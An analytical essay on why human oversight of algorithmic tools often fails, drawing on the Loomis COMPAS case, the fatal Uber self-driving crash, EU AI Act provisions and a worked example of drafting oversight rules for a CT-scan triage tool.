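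Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. That distinction would be hard to enforce because it depends on what a judge is thinking. Justice Abrahamson, also writing separately, said the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers, and the majority had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. Trial judges, with less time and less help, now had to decide how much weight to give a tool that the state's highest court poorly understood.

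In the court's defence, it had to rule on one man's appeal, not on the state's policy. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence had it been imposed without them. So the scores may not have harmed Loomis. The ruling matters more for later defendants. Northpointe's successor, equivant, announced in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. It quoted the court's condition of proper use but did not mention the missing validation study.

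### A question that one case can't answer

The court also cautioned that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. One analysed data on 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found the tool far more likely to overstate risk for Black defendants than for white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

A judge who has read this caution may have to decide the case of a Black defendant with a score of eight. She knows the score may be too high, but the bias is a difference between two groups' error rates, so the caution can't help her work out whether this defendant's score is wrong, or by how much. She could ignore the caution, in which case it has no effect, or lower every Black defendant's score by a point, which would introduce a racial rule of her own.

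European law creates a similar expectation. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) explains that scholars hope human oversight will make AI fairer by correcting bias, providing someone to hold accountable, and bringing empathy to decisions. The paper interprets Article 14 of the AI Act as partly serving the first purpose, since overseers have to notice anomalies, potentially including unfair ones. In one of its examples, software analyses passenger records to find possible criminals on flights. Police officers review the results before anyone investigates a passenger, allegedly in part because they can counterbalance the software's bias.

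An officer who reviews the passengers flagged by screening software may not notice that it wrongly flags one group more often than another. In a hypothetical week at an airport, the software screens 2,000 innocent passengers from one ethnic group and 4,000 from another, and wrongly flags 40 from each. An innocent passenger from the smaller group is therefore twice as likely to be flagged (2 per cent against 1 per cent). The officer sees 80 flagged people, half from each group, which looks even-handed. She could clear all 80 and still not notice the disparity, because she would need to know how many passengers from each group the software did not flag, and she never sees those passengers.

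An officer can detect some discrimination from a single case, such as when the software's explanation shows that it flagged a passenger because of his surname. But she may also be biased herself without knowing it. The judges who were harsher on Black defendants than on others with the same score may each have had a plausible reason in every case, so the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of overrides.

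The remedy is to give the task to whoever has the data. Someone who reviews a system's results as a whole can calculate error rates by group, if the organisation keeps the right records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that, for AI agents, those records need to cover what the agents did as well as what they predicted. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly supports fairness, and that one reason is its lack of provisions for oversight by the organisation as a whole. The Act requires providers to monitor performance, but it still makes the person who oversees a system under Article 14 partly responsible for a problem she usually can't see.

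### The person closest to the machine takes the blame

In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish described what she calls a *moral crumple zone*. The front of a car crumples in a crash to absorb the force and protect the people inside. Similarly, a person who had limited control over an automated system may bear the public's anger when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

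In Detroit, for example, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. According to Green, representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The investigation was poor, but the detective had not chosen the system, which by the chief's own account was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

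The death of Elaine Herzberg is a harder case because the operator made a serious mistake. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

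| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier movements each time | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back its brakes for one second, without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
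| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If the car could no longer avoid a collision after that second, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off while the car drove itself. The design relied on the operator in the situations where she had the least time to react. This is also an example of the first error, because a car with such limited emergency braking would hardly have been acceptable on a public road without someone at the wheel.

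The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found contributing factors at Uber and in Arizona's government, and it criticised federal policy. The outcome of the criminal cases differed from the NTSB's findings.

| Level | What the NTSB found | What it recommended | What prosecutors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Her phone distracted her throughout the trip; if attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its impact | Nothing | Charged her with negligent homicide in 2020; she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation |
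| Company | It assessed risks poorly, removed the second operator from its cars and rarely checked what the remaining one was doing | Finish setting up a safety management system | Announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal liability |
| State | Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for tests and had not created one since the crash | Require an application with a plan for inattentive operators, and have experts review it | No charges |
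| Federal government | Companies could choose whether to submit safety assessments, and the regulator had no adequate process for evaluating them | Make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them | No charges |

The NTSB also listed Herzberg's actions as a factor, because she crossed the road outside a crosswalk and tests found drugs in her blood that can impair judgement.

The NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations. In the sixth, which is not in the table, it asked the association of state motor vehicle departments to tell its members about the crash. Yet the operator was the only person prosecutors charged. This does not prove injustice, because the NTSB looks for ways to prevent future accidents and by law does not assign blame, while a prosecutor has to show that a particular defendant committed a crime. Phone records showed that the operator, whose job was to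 watch the road, was streaming a television show.

The operator was only partly a crumple zone, because she could have prevented the crash, and her looking at her phone contributed to it. But others had set her working conditions. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had gone from two operators per car to one less than five months before the crash, while General Motors' Cruise used two. It also reported that Uber's self-driving unit had neither a separate safety division nor a formal safety plan. The NTSB called long periods of distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, which means a company can expect them and plan for them. Uber had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely looked at the recordings.

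The changes Uber made afterwards indicate which level could do most about the risk. Uber put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and allowed the car to brake hard even when it could not avoid a crash. Fortune reported Uber's claim to the NTSB that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The operator could not have made any of these changes, and convicting her did not bring them about.

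### Nobody can stop the system

In the last of the four errors, an organisation can also substitute governance for oversight. It has policies, committees and named officers, and assumes that someone there can stop the system.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term *fictional human oversight* for arrangements in which the reviewer can't exercise independent judgement in practice. It proposes checking whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their own organisation, and whether the institution can slow down, challenge and, if necessary, stop the system. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) similarly argues that oversight breaks down when people remain in the process but have to work too fast, can't see the data, or belong to an organisation that rewards speed over checking. Neither paper measures how common these problems are.

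A hospital can govern its use of AI and still be unable to stop a faulty system, even if everyone does their job. Suppose it uses a tool that flags suspected bleeds on CT scans and reorders the radiologist's reading list. The hospital's AI policy makes a safety committee responsible for the tool, but the committee meets monthly and can only recommend suspending it. The IT department can switch it off, but only on a director's instruction. The radiologist can dismiss a flag but can't turn the tool off. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, an update sends every suspected bleed to the bottom of the list. Nobody on duty has the authority to stop the tool, even though the hospital has a policy, a committee and a human in the loop.

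A drill would reveal this better than an audit of documents. The hospital could pick a random hour, ask the staff on duty to take the tool out of service, and time them. Gaube and colleagues warn that it is hard to test whether oversight meets legal requirements, because the criteria are hard to turn into measurements, but the time it takes to stop a tool is at least easy to measure. They also warn that attackers may target the oversight arrangements themselves, so a hospital should not let everyone switch off a tool that patients depend on.

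Governments can make the same mistake. By the time of the NTSB's report, the federal road safety regulator had published three versions of its policy on automated vehicles, but the policy did not include a way to evaluate a self-driving system. A state official who read it could have believed that the federal government was checking the cars.

### Objections

Some people want a person to make certain decisions even if an algorithm would make them more accurately. Corrêa and colleagues imagine a teacher who notices that a student keeps failing, talks to him, and learns that he has an undiagnosed learning disability or looks after his younger siblings. She can give him more time or a different kind of test. Software that applied the same standard to everyone would miss the reason he was failing. Part of the value of human judgement for such a student is that someone listens to him, which experiments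 that count errors don't measure.

Green accepts much of this, and agrees that individual justice sometimes requires human judgement. He argues that in those cases governments should let people decide, instead of giving them an algorithm to supervise. In experiments with simulated cases, risk scores made judges, law students and members of the public give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. A judge who starts from a score may therefore not exercise the judgement that individual justice requires. This is a good reply for sentencing, but it's weaker for a welfare office that handles thousands of claims, where the alternative to an official with an algorithm may be a queue of several months.

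A related argument is that human oversight keeps someone morally responsible, since nobody can hold software to account. But a moral crumple zone also gives people someone to hold responsible. The difference is whether that person met Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility, such as having enough power and knowledge.

Another objection is that modern laws don't make this substitution. The AI Act's high-risk rules, for instance, require human oversight alongside other safeguards. Green, who wrote about the Commission's 2021 proposal, acknowledged that several policies he surveyed also require assessments before use. But he replied that these policies still omit most of what he wants. They ban few uses, pay little attention to how much discretion a decision needs, don't require tests of people working with the algorithm, and give the public no vote.

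The objection is right that the AI Act's high-risk rules are not an example of the first error. Green's reply shows that the other safeguards have gaps, but that does not make the rules an example of the error. The high-risk duties do not yet apply, so it is not yet known whether hospitals and employers will treat the overseer as a substitute in practice.

Institutional oversight can fail too. A city council may approve a 200-page report that no member has read, and an agency may collect public comments and change nothing. New York's bias audit requirement has achieved little with hardly any enforcement. Green calls strong public participation an open challenge and relies on existing procedures, in which a council can refuse permission and a court can check how an agency responded to comments. He gives no evidence that these procedures have kept harmful algorithms out of use more often than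 human oversight has limited their damage. This is a weakness in his argument, because he demands such evidence for human oversight.

He could answer that his proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency, which may not use an algorithm it can't justify, whereas many existing rules allow the algorithm as long as a person is present. Even a careless review would record who approved the tool, which would make it harder to blame a detective or a caseworker later. But a careless review could also give a bad tool the authority of a democratic vote.

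### Confusion or convenience?

The most serious objection to the distinction is that bad policy may have little to do with conceptual confusion. A reviewer is cheaper than a validation study, and an agency that has already paid for a tool has reasons to keep it. Green himself describes vendors and agencies that take credit for an algorithm's successes and blame its operators for the failures, which suggests they understand the difference well enough to exploit it. Detroit's police chief knew how often his system was wrong. Uber saved a salary on every shift by removing the second operator, regardless of what it believed about oversight.

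*Loomis* is a more plausible example of real confusion. The justices had no product to sell or budget to protect, and they took the criticism of COMPAS seriously enough to list it. Yet they responded to doubts about the tool by relying on the discretion of individual judges. They may also have been influenced by courts' reluctance to take a tool away from the rest of the justice system when deciding a single appeal.

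An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could ask three groups of officials whether they would approve a risk tool that nobody has validated. The first group would read only about the tool. The second would also read that a trained person reviews every result. The third would read everything the second group read, plus a short explanation that the reviewer can't find out whether the tool is valid or treats groups of people differently.

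Suppose 30 per cent of the first group approve the tool, compared with 60 per cent of those who read about the reviewer and 35 per cent of those who also get the explanation. Since the officials' interests are the same in all three groups, confusion would explain most of the increase from 30 to 60 per cent. If approval stays at 60 per cent even with the explanation, the officials probably have other reasons to want a reviewer, such as political cover. The finding in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that people trust a system more when a person is involved makes the initial increase plausible, but it does not cover the effect of the explanation.

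Approving an imaginary tool has no consequences, so researchers would also need evidence from real agencies. They could compare cities that require agencies to answer separate questions about a tool and its overseer with similar cities that don't, counting the unvalidated tools in use and the wrongful arrests or refused benefits that follow. Minutes and emails could show why an agency skipped a validation study. If officials wrote that they didn't need one because a caseworker would check the results, the confusion did harm. If they wrote that the study cost too much and that the caseworker would satisfy critics, a clearer definition would not have changed their decision.

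## How the two levels can be joined

Human oversight and governance can both be in place and still fail because they aren't connected. If a radiologist rejects the same false alarm from an AI tool every night and tells nobody, the regulator can't act on what she knows. If the regulator orders hospitals to oversee the tool but her employer gives her ten seconds per scan, the order achieves very little.

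### What has to go up

Gaube and colleagues describe two kinds of message an overseer can send to another layer. She can ask that layer to intervene because she can't reduce a risk herself, or she can pass on information that helps it assess a risk. A rule should treat these differently, because a request needs an answer. When the CT tool starts to flag every scan from a new scanner, the radiologist can dismiss the flags one by one, but she can't retrain the tool, so she needs a named person who has to reply by a fixed time. For a single odd flag, a log entry is enough.

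Records of overrides and near misses are most useful to others if they include the software version, the make of scanner and the reason for the override. The safety staff who review these records can also use signs that don't come from a diagnosis, such as requests for IT support or a tool taking longer than usual to process a scan, both of which Gaube and colleagues list in their radiology case.

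Paperwork can deter overrides, so recording an override should take little effort. Air traffic control systems automatically log every action by a controller, including radio conversations. Hospital software could automatically store the scan, the scanner and the version, so that the radiologist only has to select a reason with one click.

Even automatic logs have gaps. An insulin pump's records may not show that the patient was ill or had been running, so a clinician who reads them later may see a drop in glucose but not its cause. A hospital may also lose track of night scans it sends to an outside reading service, because the service may use a different AI tool.

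Lawyers can also keep information about accidents from spreading. Manheim and Homewood see a strong public-policy argument against letting companies keep accidents secret or settle claims without admitting fault, because a report made after the harm can only protect other people if they hear about it. A hospital that pays an injured patient to stay silent keeps the case from every other hospital that uses the same tool.

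### What has to come down

An overseer depends on different people for her authority, time and training, the thresholds she applies, and the power to stop the system. The hospital's managers can limit how many scans she reads in an hour and put in writing that she may contradict the tool without asking a senior colleague. The developer knows best how poor an image can be before the tool becomes unreliable. The safety committee can set the point at which she must escalate, for example three similar errors in one shift. Someone on duty must have the power to stop the tool.

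These conditions can lapse without anyone deciding to end them. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain. This arrangement fails once the operator uses the car to transport children. Similarly, a regulator might approve the CT tool assuming that a senior radiologist reads every scan, and a hospital might later have a trainee read the night scans. The regulator should therefore state in the approval what it assumes about the overseer, and the hospital should have to report when that is no longer true.

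### From accountability back to design

Reports can reach the top level without changing anything. Verdiesen and colleagues' grid for autonomous weapons has no arrow from the accounting after a mission back to the choices made before deployment, such as the rules of engagement and the weapon's level of control. An inquiry could establish exactly why a strike went wrong, and the next mission could still begin with the same rules and level of control.

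Manheim and Homewood suggest why the two levels don't connect automatically. In their account, feedback after deployment exists only if someone set it up beforehand, or if a later decision by a governing or overseeing body leads to a change in the system, so somebody has to be responsible for it in both cases.

The air traffic control case includes such a loop. Controllers report incidents, and design teams log and discuss them, then turn some of the lessons into features of the next version of the software. The teams also record errors that harmed nobody. Changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them. A comparable rule for the CT tool could require the developer to respond in writing to each confirmed fault, explaining what it changed or why it changed nothing.

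### Overseeing the overseers

The people who receive the reports may be no more reliable than the people who send them. In 2023 Johann Laux, a legal scholar at the University of Oxford, based a theory of oversight on that suspicion.

Laux divides overseers by whether they take part in the initial decision. A *first-degree* overseer can change what that decision will be, as the radiologist does when she rejects a flag before signing her report. A *second-degree* overseer, such as an auditor or an appeal body, can only correct a decision that already exists. At Meta, content moderators who decide whether a post stays online are first-degree overseers. The company's Oversight Board is a second-degree overseer. In 2022, for example, it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta had removed from Facebook.

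Developers are harder to assign to one level. An engineer who decides how suspicious a card payment must be before the software blocks it affects every later decision, although she never sees one. Laux would give developers oversight duties case by case, where the user's oversight would otherwise be ineffective.

Both kinds of overseer may lack competence or have bad incentives. Laux's remedy comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because its institutions assume that officials might abuse their power. Laux calls the equivalent for AI *institutionalised distrust* and reduces it to six principles:

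- *Justification*: whoever appoints overseers has to show, preferably with tests, that they can do the job.
- *Periodical mandates*: auditors rotate, so that they don't go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again.
- *Collective decisions*: several people decide together, because any one of them may have bad motives.
- *Limited competence of institutions*: no oversight body holds all the power, and bodies with similar expertise check one another.
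- *Justiciability and accountability*: people whom a decision harms can appeal or sue.
- *Transparency*: the public can learn whether the oversight is real, whether the overseers use AI themselves, and how well they perform.

Rotating assessors is directly relevant to the CT tool, because its developer chooses and pays the outside body that assesses it. But an assessor who changes clients every few years has less time to learn how any one tool fails. Laux acknowledges this conflict and suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

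He also thinks the AI Act's rule that two people must verify each face match should require a third if the aim is better judgement, because two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their opinions. Suppose again that each verifier independently rejects 80 per cent of wrong matches and 5 per cent of right ones.

| Who must confirm the match | Wrong matches that get through | Right matches confirmed |
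|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 20% | 95% |
| Both of two | 4% | 90% |
| At least two of three | 10% | 99% |

The panel of three does better than a single verifier on both counts, which supports Laux. But the pair lets the fewest wrong matches through, so a legislature that mainly fears wrongful arrests has good reason to keep it.

Nobody has tested the six principles as a set. Laux expects them to improve incentives more reliably than competence, and he says that researchers have to study the overseers of each system to find out which biases affect them. He also wrote mainly about public bodies and a draft of the AI Act. His principles are most useful as a list of questions about the second-degree overseer, whom most writing on human oversight takes for granted.

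### Forms that make the gaps visible

Gaube and colleagues' template is a form for describing who oversees an AI system and how. Users fill in four entries for the task layer. For each layer of oversight, they fill in four matching entries and four more for the steps of its loop. With three layers of oversight, the form has 28 entries, though users may skip any that don't apply.

In four desk exercises, co-authors who knew each field filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and head CT scans. They found that it clarified who was responsible for what and exposed dependencies they might otherwise have overlooked.

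The hiring case has the clearest result. Filling in the form exposed a risk that responsibility would be spread across two designated overseers. The software transcribes video interviews and scores each applicant, but its transcripts are poor when the sound is bad or English isn't the applicant's first language. A hiring manager can ignore one applicant's score, a technician watches for shifts between groups, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is unfair. Either of the last two may stop the software, but the completed form leaves that decision to each person's discretion and doesn't specify who should act first, so each could reasonably wait for the other.

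The insulin case has no compliance layer. Of the four cases, only the air traffic case has a separate part on how information moves between the layers. The blank template has no such part, so anyone who uses it to join oversight to governance should probably add one.

Manheim and Homewood offer a shorter form, with seven fields for each method of supervision. A hospital might fill it in like this for the CT tool:

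| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Oversight or control | A radiologist checks the tool's result before signing each report |
| Time-scope and type | During use; human control |
| Risks mitigated | False flags and missed bleeds |
| Human involvement | In the loop, one radiologist per scan |
| Feasibility conditions | At least three minutes per scan; permission to contradict the tool |
| Failure modes | Tiredness at night; too much trust in a scan without a flag |
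| Review plan | A test with known cases twice a year and after each software update |

The feasibility conditions let an inspector check whether the oversight is workable in practice, not just documented. If a condition says "at least three minutes per scan", for example, the inspector can compare it with the night shift's workload.

Manheim and Homewood also adapted a five-level *maturity model* from one Microsoft researchers published for responsible AI. At level 1, a team hasn't defined its risks, and any controls it has give false assurance. At level 2, it has a partial list of risks, but its methods miss important ones. At level 3, it matches risks and methods correctly and publicly, but has no process that covers every important risk. At level 4, it does this and weighs the trade-offs, but only in some phases of development or without continuous monitoring. At level 5, it covers all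 appropriate risks, including those others have disclosed in similar systems, and publishes its measures before using the system, even internally.

A high level mainly shows that a team plans, monitors and publishes well. To measure results when no better measure exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates: coverage × detection × remediation. If radiologists check 80 per cent of the tool's results, notice 60 per cent of the errors in them and correct 90 per cent of those in time, they remove about 43 per cent of all errors (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9). The formula leaves out errors that overseers introduce, so a hospital should also report how often they wrongly override the tool.

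Manheim and Homewood report no trial of the form or the maturity model. The template has been tried in desk exercises, but these can't show that completing it makes a hospital safer. Researchers could test this by giving the template to half of a group of hospitals and comparing how soon each half notices a simulated fault.

### Four roles inside one company

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary way for providers to comply with the AI Act, also divides responsibility. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the drafters assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

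Under Commitment 8 of that chapter, a company allocates four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The names resemble a common division in risk management, where typically a board oversees, the managers who build and sell the product own its risks, a separate team supports and monitors them, and auditors check that the arrangement works. The company also has to give the people given these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

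The commitment mostly concerns one company's internal workings, but it also connects the company to the regulator. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each company describes the allocation in its safety framework and notifies the AI Office of that framework. The chapter also says companies should keep records before anything goes wrong, because by the time they learn of a serious incident, the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten.

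The AI Office needs enough staff to read what it receives. When the code came out in 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the chapter asked for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also wanted a dedicated whistleblower channel so that employees could report risks their managers had decided not to pass on.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets the commitment and concentrates on the four responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It combines a legal analysis with best practices from other safety-critical industries and turns them into a checklist. A company can use the checklist to allocate the roles, but measuring whether they prevent incidents would take a different kind of study. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a section that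 illustrates the same responsibilities from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, so it doesn't test them either.

A hospital could adopt the code's roles even though the code doesn't apply to it. The hospital where nobody on duty could stop a faulty CT tool had a committee to oversee the risk, but nobody was responsible for managing it at two in the morning.

### Drafting a rule for the CT tool

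Suppose a health ministry's draft says that hospitals must use the CT tool "under appropriate human oversight". The person drafting it could replace that phrase by taking one harm at a time and going through five steps:

1. Name the harm.
2. Ask at which level someone can see it.
3. Ask who can act in time. Manheim and Homewood warn of cases in which harm arrives faster than a person can understand and react.
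4. Assign the duty to that person or body, with the means to carry it out.
5. State what evidence would show that the rule works.

| Harm | Where someone can see it | Who can act in time | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false flag leads to a wrong report | On the scan | The radiologist | The hospital gives her the time and authority to reject the flag | Her correct and wrongful overrides on cases with known diagnoses |
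| The tool moves an urgent scan to the bottom of the list | In the waiting times | Nobody reliably, since no one approves each change | The developer builds in a limit, so that an emergency scan goes to the top after 30 minutes | The longest waits, including in a drill with a reversed list |
| The tool misses small bleeds on one make of scanner | Single cases on the scan; the pattern in pooled records | The radiologist for one patient; the developer and regulator for later ones | Split between both levels | Test results for radiologists; days until a simulated fault leads to a warning |
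| The tool and the radiologists miss the same kind of bleed, and nobody finds out | Nowhere | Nobody | None that an overseer could fulfil | None without a special study |

Detecting the scanner fault requires both levels. In the example of 200 hospitals with 20 scans a day each, a faulty update doubles the tool's misses from one to two per 1,000 scans. If radiologists catch 60 per cent of the misses, one hospital would record about nine corrections in a year instead of four, which could still be chance, but all the hospitals together would record about 34 in a week instead of 17.

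The signal is much clearer when corrections are grouped by make of scanner. If a tenth of the scans come from the affected make, corrections on those scans rise from about 2 a week to about 18. The regulator could see this without waiting for a hospital to report a serious injury, but only because radiologists caught the bleeds and the software recorded where.

The drafter might therefore write:

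- The radiologist on duty may reject any result and may take the tool out of service until the safety committee has reviewed it.
- The software records each rejection with the make of scanner and the version, and sends the record to the developer and the regulator every day.
- If weekly rejections for any make exceed three times the usual number, the developer warns every hospital within 24 hours and explains in writing what it will change.
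- The regulator may order the developer to correct or withdraw the tool.

With ten makes of scanner in equal use, the threshold in the third clause would produce a false warning by chance about once every 14 weeks. A higher threshold would send hospitals fewer false warnings but delay the real ones.

The regulator could test the rule by adding simulated rejections to the data and counting the days until hospitals receive a warning. It should test radiologists separately with known cases, because a hospital that reports no rejections may have an excellent tool or staff who are too tired to notice its errors.

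The procedure stops at the second step for the shared blind spot. If the tool and every radiologist miss the same kind of small bleed, and the patients recover or die without a further scan, no radiologist overrides the tool and the pooled records look normal. Manheim and Homewood note that further review can catch a reviewer's slips but can't help if reviewers lack the understanding to recognise a failure. A second radiologist or a stricter reporting duty would not help these patients. The ministry could pay for a study in which some patients also have a more sensitive scan, which might reveal the harm. Until then, the rule should state that neither the radiologist's signature nor the tool's certificate protects patients from this kind of miss.
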